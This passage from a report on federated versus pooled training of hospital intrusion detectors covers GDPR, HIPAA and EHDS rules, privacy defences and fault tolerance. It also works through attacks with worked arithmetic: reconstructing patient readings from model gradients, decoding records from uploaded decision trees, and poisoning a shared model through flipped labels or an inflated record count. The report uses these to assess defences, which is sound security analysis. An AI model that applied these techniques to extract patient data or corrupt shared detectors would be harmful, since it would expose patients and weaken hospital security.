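Its principle of data minimisation restricts personal data to what is "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. A related principle limits how long an organisation may keep data that identify people. The feature test matters here because a hospital group that wanted patient readings in its pool would have to explain why it needed them for a gain of 0.011 in MCC. Data minimisation could also count against pooling itself. If distributed training gives an equally good classifier, a regulator can ask why the hospitals need to copy personal data at all, so the legal case for pooling partly depends on how much pooling improves detection.

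Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, the management of health services on the basis of law, or research with suitable safeguards. Asking every patient for consent to train an attack detector would hardly be practical. The GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only so far as the processing is strictly necessary, and a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions for health data. A hospital would need to rely on another exception, often through national law, or keep health data out of the pool. Large-scale processing of health data also requires an impact assessment beforehand.

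The regulation also covers outages. Article 32 requires security that fits the risk, and its examples include pseudonymisation, encryption and the ability to restore access to data promptly after an incident.

Pseudonymised data usually remain personal data, but they may not be personal for a pool operator who holds only the coded records and cannot get the key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this can depend on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people concerned. Two months later, in its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, a change that might have put some pools of coded data outside the GDPR.

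According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (22 October 2026), the member states' agreed negotiating position keeps the existing definition, adds standards for pseudonymisation, and includes safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data to train AI. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". Talks on the final text had to wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position, so the existing GDPR still governs a pool set up in late 2026.

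### What HIPAA asks

In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule applies to electronic health information that identifies patients, wherever a healthcare provider or its contractor keeps it. The current text, in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires providers and contractors to ensure the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of that information. Critics of the central server raise the same three concerns when they call it a single point of failure.

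To keep data available, the rule requires an organisation to have plans for making exact backup copies and restoring lost data, and procedures for keeping the critical processes that protect the data running in an emergency. A pool of protected information with no backup would break the rule. A tested standby server would help a pool comply, though the rule does not specifically require one.

The rule is less strict about encryption, which it marks as "addressable". This means that an organisation must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate. If it decides against encryption, it must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. The rule also requires organisations to review audit logs and access reports regularly, which creates some of the demand for security classifiers.

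A company that runs the pool for several hospitals would be a "business associate", and each hospital would need a written contract requiring the company to follow the Security Rule and report security incidents. HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule lets such a contractor combine data from several providers for analysis that serves their own healthcare operations, which probably include security monitoring. The Privacy Rule also limits most such uses to the minimum necessary, which resembles the GDPR's minimisation principle.

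In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule that would, among other changes, require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from a trade group for makers of health record software, criticises this wording for not naming the standards, which would leave hospitals to guess how to comply.

HHS has moved the expected date of the final rule revising the HIPAA Security Rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. Meanwhile, healthcare organisations continue under the existing rule, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes. HHS has made progress on a separate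 Privacy Rule change, mainly about coordinated care and patients' access to their own records. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed that change on 3 December 2026 in *Department of Health and Human Services*.

### The European Health Data Space

*Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data. The scheme's rules on reusing data for purposes other than care come closest to endorsing a well-guarded central store. *Anonymisation, Pseudonymisation and Secure Processing Environments* (Rak, 2024), written shortly before the regulation was adopted, describes the procedure. To get a permit from a national health data access body, an applicant must show a justified purpose and adequate guarantees. The applicant then works on the data in a secure processing environment. The data are anonymised in principle, and pseudonymised only if the purpose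 requires it.

According to *European Health Data Space (EHDS)*, an unofficial guide, health data may be used to train and test algorithms, but users may not try to identify anyone. Article 73 of the regulation allows only authorised people to access the data, and they may download only non-personal data. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier trained on pseudonymised records would fail that test because it stores those records. Another type of model might pass if the operator were satisfied that nobody could recover personal data from it.

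The EU scheme for reusing health data will not be available for pooling security logs any time soon. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) gives 26 March 2027 as the general date of application. Further parts apply from 2029 to 2035, with most of the rules on reuse starting in 2029. The technical specifications are also unfinished. *M7.4 Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2025) is a draft produced for an EU-funded project. The regulation's list of data to share concentrates on material such as health records, insurance claims and the output of medical devices. Readings from a heart monitor fit that list, but a hospital's firewall or audit logs probably do not. Hospitals that want to pool such logs would have to arrange it themselves under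 the GDPR, though they could copy the scheme's permits, supervised workspaces and export checks.

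## Does keeping records at each hospital keep them private?

Keeping records at each hospital avoids a pooled copy that a thief could steal, but it does not guarantee privacy. Each hospital computes its model update from its records, and someone who has the update can sometimes reconstruct records from it. How much they learn depends on the type of model, how much training the hospital does before sending anything, and who sees the update.

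The operator of the coordinating server receives every hospital's update. Researchers often assume this operator is "honest-but-curious", meaning they follow the agreed procedure but study the updates they receive. A malicious operator can also alter the model before sending it out, so that the updates reveal more about the hospitals' records. The other hospitals see less, but they still receive the shared model.

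### Working a record back out of an update

Each training step uses the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the model's error score (the loss, L) would change if that parameter rose slightly. The first layer of a neural network turns one event's measurements, x, into outputs:

z = Wx + b

W is a grid of weights and b is a list of offsets called biases. Raising the weight W_ij by a tiny amount raises the output z_i by x_j times that amount, while raising the bias b_i raises z_i by exactly the same amount. If e_i is the effect of z_i on the loss, usually called the error at that output, then

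∂L/∂W_ij = e_i · x_j and ∂L/∂b_i = e_i.

Dividing the weight's gradient, e_i x_j, by the bias's gradient, e_i, gives the original measurement x_j, as long as e_i is not zero. The error e_i cancels, so the operator does not need to know it. Sending updated parameters instead of gradients does not prevent this. After one plain training step, each parameter has changed by its gradient times the step size, which also cancels.

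Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression, a model with a single output, on one attack record. The patient's heart rate is 92, systolic pressure 141 and blood oxygen 95, and the model gives the record a 0.7 probability of being an attack. The error for this model is the predicted probability minus the true label (1 for an attack), so it is −0.3. The gradients are −27.6, −42.3 and −28.5 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the patient's original readings of 92, 141 and 95. The negative bias gradient also reveals the label, since only attacks give a negative error.

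Hospitals normally rescale their inputs before training, so the operator would get rescaled values, but this may give little protection. In the federated logistic regression that Almohammadi and colleagues trained, the hospitals send the server the sums it needs to calculate the common scale, so the operator could undo the rescaling.

### Why batches and repeated steps make recovery harder

Suppose the hospital trains on two records at once. The second is a normal event with readings of 70, 118 and 98. The model gave it a 0.2 probability of attack, so its error is +0.2. The hospital sends only the average gradient, and the same division gives a heart rate of 136, a pressure of 187 and an oxygen level of 89. These readings belong to neither patient, though they would be plausible for someone very ill.

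Errors can be harder to spot in a reconstructed table row than in a reconstructed photograph. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *No More Guessing* that this has contributed to an impression that tabular data are less vulnerable. Their attack includes an algebraic test that the attacker can use to confirm that a recovered row is genuine. The attack works only if a malicious server sends specially chosen parameters over several rounds and participants train on them without checking them.

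A network with many neurons in its first layer gives an attacker more chances to recover a record. In a common design, a neuron switches off when z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, is zero or less, and a record that leaves the neuron off adds nothing to its gradient. If only one record in a batch switches a neuron on, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns the record exactly.

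*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) builds on this by using recovered records to expose others. The attacker uses their own copy of the model to calculate a recovered record's share of the gradient, then subtracts it. Some neurons then have only one unknown record left, which the attacker can also recover. In one batch of 256, successive passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records, a total of 61, before the process stalled.

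Of their eight datasets, the closest to medical-device data consists of measurements from smartphone motion sensors. An honest-but-curious server recovered the following shares from a single update:

| Records in the batch | Share recovered | Records recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 64 |
| 128 | 47.5% | about 61 |
| 256 | 11.5% | about 29 |
| 1,024 | 2.0% | about 20 |

A malicious server with one batch of similar data for calibration could set the model's biases to recover every record in batches of up to 512.

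Unusual records were recovered first because they activate neurons that other records do not. A patient with extreme readings is therefore probably at more risk of exposure than a typical one.

These experiments used an untrained network and a single training step per update, and the researchers left federated averaging to future work. The attack weakens when a hospital takes several steps per update, because the hospital's model changes after the first step. The operator's copy then no longer matches it, and the subtraction is no longer exact. The hospital with 8,000 records in the earlier example takes 80 steps per round, so its update is the sum of 80 gradients, each from a slightly different model.

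A small hospital has less of this protection. When Almohammadi and colleagues divided their data unevenly, the smallest simulated site had 83 training records. The batch size was 256, so the site took only one training step per round. Its logistic regression had a single output, so the server could extract only one mixture of the 83 records. A network with a thousand neurons in its first layer would have been much riskier, since the smartphone attack recovered all of the data at a batch size below 83 and about half at one above it.

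Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reached a more reassuring result for images. Their attack starts from a guess at the image, computes the update that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the one the hospital sent. They judged reconstruction improbable, even from an update based on one image, when the attack targets a modern image model and the server is honest-but-curious with no prior knowledge of the hospital's images. They left open whether this holds for other kinds of data.

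Security classifiers for hospitals mostly learn from tables, often with small networks, which puts them nearer to the vulnerable cases, though training settings also matter. The medical-device detector in AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026), *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, has only 46 inputs, but its neurons never switch off completely and each site makes two passes through its data in batches of 256. Both features would make it harder to recover records exactly by division.

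### What an attacker can learn without recovering a record

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a hospital trained on it. Models tend to fit their training records better than new ones, so an unusually low error on a record is evidence that it was in the training data. Membership can reveal a diagnosis. For example, if a hospital trained a classifier on traffic from the pumps in its cancer ward, an attacker who shows that a patient's pump data were in the training set learns that the patient was in that ward.

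Property inference means learning facts about a whole dataset, such as what share of a hospital's events are attacks or which devices it uses. This may matter less to patients than to the security team, because an intruder who learns that a hospital has never seen a certain attack knows to try it.

Almohammadi and colleagues list both as threats that their framework does not stop. Some properties of a site's data can be calculated directly. Each site sends the sum of each input and its number of training records, so dividing the heart rate sum by the number of records gives the site's average heart rate.

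### What uploaded decision trees reveal

Decision trees store cut-off values taken from the training data. A branch might require a pulse below 60 and a gap between packets above 0.4 seconds. It ends in a leaf, which stores statistics about the training records that reached it.

In *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025), the attacker turns those statistics into counts. Gradient boosting starts by giving every record the same predicted probability, p. In the first tree, each record then adds p(1 − p) to a leaf total called H. Each normal record adds p to a second total, G, and each attack adds p − 1. The leaf therefore holds

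N = H / [p(1 − p)] records, of which N · p − G are attacks.

With p = 0.5, a leaf with H = 3 and G = 4 holds 12 records, two of them attacks. The attacker writes down 12 rows, each with the ranges that lead to that leaf, and labels two of them as attacks. Later trees divide the same records differently. For each tree, the attacker uses an optimisation program to search for the assignment of rows to leaves that best matches the totals, which narrows the ranges.

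Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this on health data split among three participants, one of whom was the attacker. Across five federated systems, the attack correctly reconstructed 73% to 87% of the values in a stroke dataset, and up to 96% for its five most important columns. On a smaller diabetes dataset, it reconstructed 54% to 73%. A reconstructed number counted as correct if it was close enough to the true value, such as within about 17 units for average glucose. For a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, simply guessing the average would count as correct about a quarter of the time, so these scores overstate what the attacker learns from the trees.

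The models predicted disease, but the method also applies to models that detect network attacks. Almohammadi and colleagues' best federated detector also uses gradient boosting, and each site uploads trees trained only on its own data. The researchers acknowledge that these trees expose cut-off values and leaf statistics. If each hospital runs the combined detector itself, it also holds the other hospitals' trees.

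### Secure aggregation

Ordinary encryption protects a hospital's model update only on its way to the server. *EnDuSecFed* (Shrimali, Gajjar and colleagues, 2026) encrypts each hospital's update to a model of lung-cancer risk, but the server decrypts every update before combining them. The server also gives all the hospitals the same key, so a hospital that intercepted another's message could probably read it.

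Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every parameter. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

Take the three hospitals from the federated averaging example, with 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 records and local values of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter. Each multiplies its value by its number of records, which gives 1,600, 900 and 1,000. Suppose the masks are 5,200 for hospitals A and B, −3,100 for A and C, and 740 for B and C. The first hospital in each pair adds the mask and the second subtracts it:

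- A sends 1,600 + 5,200 − 3,100 = 3,700.
- B sends 900 − 5,200 + 740 = −3,560.
- C sends 1,000 + 3,100 − 740 = 3,360.

The server adds these to get 3,500 and divides by the 10,000 records, which gives 0.35, the same result as without masks. Yet none of the three messages resembles the sending hospital's own figure. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so a masked value looks completely random.

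If C loses its connection before sending, the other two messages add up to 140 instead of 2,500, because they still contain the masks shared with C. To prepare for this, each hospital splits the secret seeds that generate its masks into pieces and gives them to the other hospitals. If one hospital drops out, the others send the server enough pieces to rebuild that hospital's masks and remove them from the total.

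AL-Mashakbah and colleagues measured the overhead of masking on 20 simulated medical-device gateways, 16 of which took part in each round. Uploads grew by 9.7%, and masking took 0.12 seconds per round on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The 9.7% includes a short summary of each update, called a sketch, which the server uses to look for tampering because it cannot see the update itself. A sketch has 1,024 numbers and the model has 119,812 parameters, so at equal precision the sketches account for less than one percentage point of the increase and the data needed for masking accounts for most of the rest. The sketches are sent unmasked and have no cryptographic guarantee.

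Secure aggregation also leaves the total exposed. If each hospital takes a single training step, the total is the gradient of one batch containing all their records. With three hospitals and 64 records each, the server would receive the gradient of a 192-record batch. The smartphone attack would probably still recover something from it, though the server's operator could not tell which hospital a record came from. If A and B collude, they can subtract their own figures from the total of 3,500 to find C's. With only two hospitals in the group, each can do this alone.

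Nor does the method stop TimberStrike, because that attack uses what participants receive after the server has combined the updates.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result itself. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

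Under this definition, adding or removing one person's record may change the chance of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10. This limits membership inference. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out undecided can become at most 73% sure that a record was in the training data if ε is 1, but up to 99.995% sure if ε is 10, so the guarantee is then very weak. The definition can also protect a hospital's entire dataset, in which case D and D′ differ by one hospital's records.

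The usual method has two steps:

1. Clipping limits how far one record or hospital can move the model. If an update has a length of 4 (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and the limit C is 1, the hospital divides every value by 4.
2. The hospital adds a random number to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ · C. A larger σ gives a smaller ε.

The noise added to protect privacy averages out when many participants contribute. It averages out much less across ten hospitals than across an app's thousands of phones, so protecting whole hospitals reduces accuracy more for the hospitals.

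Di Gennaro and colleagues measured both sides of the trade on the diabetes data, using a federated tree system that adds noise to the summaries from which it builds the trees:

| ε per summary | ε over all trees | AUC | Values reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0.810 | 72.8% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.781 | 70.5% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.650 | 61.6% |
| 0.125 | 25 | 0.605 | 54.4% |

At the strictest privacy setting, the model was only slightly better than guessing, and the attacker still reconstructed more than half the values. The total ε at that setting was 25, too large to guarantee much privacy.

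Medical imaging studies have met a similar difficulty. Hoang (2025), in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, trained models to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Adjusting the noise during training gave up to 80.4% accuracy with two sites, five to seven percentage points more than fixed noise. The training curves for fixed noise cover ε from 100 to 2,000, and at the lower end the error grew during training. A formal privacy guarantee with ε = 100 means almost nothing, though the noise may still hinder some attacks.

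*Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in Healthcare Networks* (Bishnu, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) combines secure aggregation with differential privacy across ten simulated hospitals. It reports ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, a clipping limit of 1 and σ = 0.5, with membership-inference leakage below 2%. These settings are inconsistent if σ has its usual meaning. Protecting a hospital's whole update at that ε and δ requires σ of about 3.7 for a single round, and training ran for 50 rounds. With σ = 0.5, one round gives ε of about 10. Even if the noise from all ten hospitals is combined before the server receives the updates, 50 rounds give ε of about 28.

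The 2% figure is therefore better read as the result of particular attacks than as evidence of a strong privacy guarantee. Bishnu and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points after they added privacy measures. That comparison concerns anonymised fields and data handling, so it does not isolate the noise's effect on accuracy. The three datasets are general network benchmarks with no patient data.

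### Which defences healthcare systems use

Among the four federated healthcare systems discussed here, only one has both defences and two have neither:

| System | What the model detects | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almohammadi and colleagues | Attacks on patient monitoring | No | No |
| Shrimali and colleagues | Lung-cancer risk | No | No |
| AL-Mashakbah and colleagues | Attacks on medical devices | Yes, with unmasked sketches | No |
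| Bishnu and colleagues | Network attacks | Yes | Yes, with little noise |

Four systems are too few to estimate a rate for the field. Almohammadi and colleagues are unusually clear about the limits of their privacy claim. They claim only data locality, meaning that the raw records stay where they are, and state that they did not encrypt the updates, aggregate them securely or add noise.

### Are updates and models personal data?

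The GDPR's test for coded records is whether someone could realistically identify the people concerned. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data by querying it.

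The opinion concerns models, but the same reasoning should apply to updates. A single-step update computed from a few dozen patient records could well be personal data when the server operator holds it, if the rows recovered from it would identify anyone. An update computed from thousands of network measurements, without addresses or patient readings, is much less likely to be personal data. Secure aggregation and enough noise would strengthen the case that an update is anonymous. If an update is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for sending it, just as it would for sending records to a pool.

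The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection considered this question when two healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information, which another participant could reconstruct, though not easily. The project ended without an extension. Swedish regulators have since increasingly described federated learning as a way to share data responsibly, provided that the organisations assess the specific risks.

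## Does distributed training remove the single point of failure?

Advocates of distributed training promise that it protects privacy and that no single machine can stop the system. Si-ahmed and colleagues write that their framework for medical devices "avoids single points of failure", but training stops if the hospital server does. The server creates the first model, chooses the patients' devices for each round, averages their updates and sends back the result. The researchers assumed stable connections throughout their experiments, so the experiments could not reveal this problem.

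Ordinary federated learning still has a single point of failure because it depends on a central server. Qammar, Karim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing federated learning with blockchain*, a review of 41 studies, list three ways the server can bring down the system: it can crash, run out of computing resources, or be compromised by an attacker and produce a false shared model. Veerapaneni and Delhibabu (2026), in *Trustworthy intelligent rooms*, claim to eliminate the single point of failure by recording updates on a blockchain, but in their design every hospital still reports to one cloud server.

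Distributed training does remove the central store of records. Whether it also makes the system harder to stop depends on what fails.

### The coordinating server goes offline

If the coordinating server in federated learning goes offline, training stops, but hospitals that run the model locally still get alarms. The same is true of a central server used only for training. Recovery is easier in federated learning because the training records never left the hospitals and a new server can restart from any hospital's copy of the model.

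Katzef, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Failure-tolerant Distributed Learning for Anomaly Detection in Wireless Networks*, measured the effect on detection. Their model learns to compress and rebuild normal network activity, and treats anything it rebuilds badly as suspicious. They removed one device or one server partway through training. Their own design, Tol-FL, divides the devices into clusters, each with its own small server. The AUCs on their wireless data were:

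| Training | Nothing fails | One device fails | A server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.82 | 0.80 | Not reported |
| Federated | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Clustered (Tol-FL) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

After losing the server, each device appears to have gone on training alone, so its model drifted towards its own data. This probably contributed more to the drop to 0.64 than the loss of the server itself. Katzef and colleagues point out that the devices could instead have stopped training and kept the models they had. Hospitals that lose their server should probably stop training too, at least for a short outage.

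### An attacker takes over the coordinating server

An attacker who controls the coordinating server can send every hospital a bad model, just as an attacker on a central training server can. A small edit can disable the detector. If the detector is a logistic regression, subtracting 5 from its bias lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.06, and almost all alarms stop.

The coordinating server can also send different models to different hospitals, so that only one of them loses its protection. Hospitals can detect this by comparing checksums (short fingerprints of a file) of the models they received. Hospitals in a federation are also well placed to test a new model before installing it, because they still hold the records they train on, unlike hospitals that sent their logs to a pool and deleted their own copies.

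An attacker who breaks into a coordinating server gets less patient data than one who breaks into a pooled dataset, but some software reduces this protection. *Flotilla* (2025), a framework for running federated learning on many devices, sends the training code itself from the server to the sites. An attacker who controlled the server could try to run their own code at each hospital, where the raw records are kept. Hospitals can avoid this by installing a fixed, reviewed training program and accepting only model parameters from the server.

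### Hospitals drop out during a round

Sites drop out of training even when nobody attacks them. *Mitigating request flooding attack in named data networking using federated learning* reports a test of an attack detector on 100 physical devices, in which 5% to 12% of the devices dropped out of a typical round because of ordinary network and hardware problems.

A server that waited for every hospital would stall when one dropped out, so systems set a time limit and average the updates received by then. The effect depends on which hospital is missing. In the earlier example, hospitals with 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 records had local values of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter, and the shared value was 0.35. If the third hospital drops out, the server computes (1,600 + 900) / 9,000 = 0.28. If only the large hospital drops out, the result is 0.95. With secure aggregation, enough hospitals must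 also remain to reconstruct the missing one's masks, or the round is lost.

A hospital that drops out partway does less harm in centralised training, because the pool already holds its earlier records and lacks only new ones. The comparison changes if a hospital never takes part. *Federated learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants* reports that when researchers left out one clinical site, the federated models lost less performance than the centralised ones on changes to single letters of DNA. For larger changes, where data were scarce, there was no consistent pattern.

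Detectors for medical devices have had little testing against the loss of a hospital or server. Bouazza, Debbi and Lakhlef describe their detector in *FTL-TSLP* as fault-tolerant and list backup copies of the model among its features. However, their fault-tolerance experiment sorted devices into "best", "acceptable" and "non-acceptable" by safety score, delay and lost packets, so that the network could isolate bad ones. They did not switch off a hospital or the central cloud server that combines the updates.

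The closest tests come from neighbouring fields. *MoFed-Guard* tests a federated detector of misbehaving vehicles in road networks. *Severity-aware hierarchical federated learning for privacy-preserving indoor emergency recognition* uses medical sensors, but to recognise emergencies instead of attacks. The table gives the vehicle results for plain federated averaging and the medical results for that system's most elaborate model. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages over the classes.

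| What the model detects | Sites that drop out | Score with all sites | Score after dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving vehicles | 20% | Macro-F1 93.07 | 91.82 |
| Misbehaving vehicles | 40% | Macro-F1 93.07 | 90.05 |
| Medical emergencies (nine simulated sites) | Each with a 20% chance | Recall 0.9891 | 0.9885 |
| Medical emergencies (nine simulated sites) | Each with a 30% chance | Recall 0.9891 | 0.9805 |

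The last of these losses nearly doubles missed emergencies, from about 11 to about 20 in every 1,000. The vehicle results come from a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point in them mean little.

Device failures had even less effect in experiments on images. Flotilla's developers killed 89 of 208 simulated devices during training, and the final accuracy was 57.4%, against 57.1% without failures. They had spread the data evenly, so the surviving devices held similar examples to the lost ones. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Clustering based on GAN* (2022) found that dropouts do more harm the more the sites' data differ.

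Hospitals are closer to the uneven case, and their dropouts are unlikely to be random. A hospital hit by ransomware may disconnect its systems, including the one used for training, and it may be the only hospital with examples of that attack. The federation then loses the records it most needs, and random dropout tests do not measure this.

### One software flaw reaches every hospital

Local copies of a detector can all fail at once if they run the same software. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and hospitals in several countries postponed treatment. Each computer had its own copy of the software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

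A shared detector is exposed to the same kind of accident however the hospitals train it. Federated learning also requires every hospital to run training software that connects to an outside server. A flaw in that software affects one server in centralised training, but in a federation it could give an attacker a way into every member's network. Installing updates at one or two hospitals first and keeping the previous version ready protects better against such a flaw than distributing the training does.

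### Standby servers

The simplest remedy for losing the coordinating server is to have a second one. Flotilla can save the state of training to disk every few rounds, so a crash loses the rounds since the last save. It can also write every change to a separate database, which a standby server uses to continue training.

Flotilla's developers tested the database method on 46 Raspberry Pi computers by killing the server after every five rounds. A new server started and loaded the saved state in under a second, then took about 171 seconds to finish the interrupted round, roughly as long as a normal round takes. Accuracy followed the same course as in a run without failures. Over 25 rounds, continually saving the state added less than two seconds to a total of 2,814 seconds.

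Those times do not include detecting the failure, which would require another service in a real system. The database and the message service that the server uses to find its devices also become components that must not fail.

A standby server also creates a privacy risk. In one test, the latest models from the 12 participating devices made up 517 MiB of the 560 MiB of saved state. For hospitals, this would be a second copy of updates from which an attacker might reconstruct records. Secure aggregation would keep the individual updates out of the database, but Flotilla does not yet include it.

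### Regional layers of servers

In a layered design, hospitals send updates to a regional server, and the regional servers pass their averages upwards. Losing a regional server cuts off only that region's hospitals. But if there is one server at the top, losing it still stops joint training everywhere.

Tol-FL has no top server. The head of each cluster averages its members' updates, and the heads then pass a running average from one to the next. Treat the three hospitals from the dropout example as cluster heads:

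1. The first sends its value, 0.2, and its record count, 8,000, to the second.
2. The second mixes in its own value, 0.9, with a weight of 1,000 / 9,000, and passes on 0.278 and a count of 9,000.
3. The third mixes in 1.0 with a weight of 1,000 / 10,000 and gets 0.35, which it sends to everyone.

Training organised around cluster heads still has points of failure, as training with a coordinating server does. When Katzef and colleagues removed a cluster head, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 because the members of that cluster also dropped out of training. The clustered design used 21.0 MB of traffic per pass through the data, compared with 28.3 MB for ordinary federated learning.

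However, each cluster head must wait for the previous one, so rounds take longer as the number of clusters grows. The second head also sees exactly what the first one sent, which is a single hospital's own update if the first cluster has only one member. The hospitals must agree on which of them act as heads and who is liable if a head tampers with the average.

The emergency-recognition system also has layers, with three zones of three simulated sites each. Its stress tests removed sites and dropped messages but did not remove a zone's server, so they do not show how much the layers help.

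### Exchange between neighbours

Gossip learning has no machine that every hospital depends on, but one hospital's failure can still disconnect others, depending on how they are linked. If hospital B is the only link between A and C, losing B cuts them off from each other. In a ring, any one hospital can fail and the rest remain connected.

If ten hospitals in a ring each send their model to both neighbours, they transfer 20 models a round, the same number as when each uploads to a server and downloads the result. But what one hospital learns takes five rounds to reach the hospital opposite, whereas a server spreads it in one. Linking every hospital to every other removes the delay but raises the number of transfers to 90 a round. The hospitals also end up with slightly different models, so a safety check of one does not fully cover the others. The Flotilla paper gives communication overhead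 and unstable convergence as reasons why decentralised training is less common.

*Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Distributed Asynchronous Federated Learning with Adaptive Termination Detection* (2025) later tested leaderless training with many more failures. Its sites train without waiting for each other and, with no server to tell them, must work out when training has finished. Between 0 and 11 of the 12 sites crashed in each run, and accuracy declined gradually as more sites failed. When a third of them failed, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without failures. The sites crashed partway through, after contributing to the model, so the test gives little evidence about hospitals that are missing from the start.

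### Rotating leaders and blockchains

In swarm learning, a design published in 2021, the members elect a leader to merge their models and can replace a leader that fails. However, a compromised hospital can still tamper with the merged model while it is the leader. The 2021 experiments tested disease diagnosis, so they do not show how well an attack detector works when its leader fails.

More recent designs use a blockchain to check the work as well as to choose who does it. *PenTiDef* (2026) describes a blockchain-coordinated intrusion detector for industrial devices. *AuditFL* (2026) uses smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, to manage each training round. Its developers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 50 simulated participants, and made up to half of them fail in a round by sending nothing or sending invalid updates. Every round still finished, and accuracy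 stayed within a few tenths of a percentage point of ordinary federated learning. They repeated each test only three times and regard failure rates above 30% as extreme.

A blockchain needs enough working members to reach agreement. Protocols designed only to survive crashes typically need a majority, so a group of three hospitals can lose one. Protocols that must also survive dishonest members need more than two-thirds of members to be honest, so a group of ten hospitals can tolerate three dishonest ones, but a group of three can tolerate none. A blockchain may therefore give a small consortium less protection than it seems to.

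Privacy can also suffer. *Proof of Reasoning for Privacy Enhanced Federated Blockchain Learning at the Edge* (2026) points out that anyone can read the blocks on a public chain, and that common consensus methods were not designed for federated learning. Only members can read a private chain, but they have to decide whom to admit. Some designs also need a validator who sees every update in a round. *PoCQ* (2026), which concerns healthcare, says two such designs "remove the central server without removing the central view".

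Veerapaneni and Delhibabu acknowledge that their ledger, which records every update, does not prevent a participant from producing corrupt ones. Staff can use it to trace a corrupt update afterwards and return to an earlier model, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

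## Can one compromised hospital corrupt the shared classifier?

An attacker who controls one hospital's training machine can send a corrupt model update without breaking into the coordinating server. Federated averaging then mixes that update into the classifier that every member installs. Distributed training therefore replaces one large target with many smaller ones. In the earlier expected-loss example, intruders get into a central store in 2% of years but into at least one of ten hospitals in 18%. Most of them would never look for the training machine, but every member of a federation depends on the defences of the weakest one. For this reason, *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* warns against assuming that federated detection is inherently more secure.

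### Flipped labels, manipulated updates and hidden triggers

In label flipping, the attacker marks some of the hospital's attack records as normal before training starts. The training software then runs as intended and produces a harmful update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) classes this as data poisoning and uses "model poisoning" for cases where the attacker writes the update directly.

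An attacker who writes the model update directly has more power than one who only corrupts labels. A hospital with 1,000 of a federation's 10,000 records can corrupt at most 10% of the labels, but it can put any numbers it likes in its update. It can also lie about its size, and if the server accepts a claim of 100,000 records, the hospital's weight in the average rises from 10% to 92%. In *XAI FL-IDS*, Gholamrezazadeh and Montazerolghaem (2025) describe a server that picks the best-scoring site's model each round and sends it to everyone, so a malicious site with the best score would supply the whole model.

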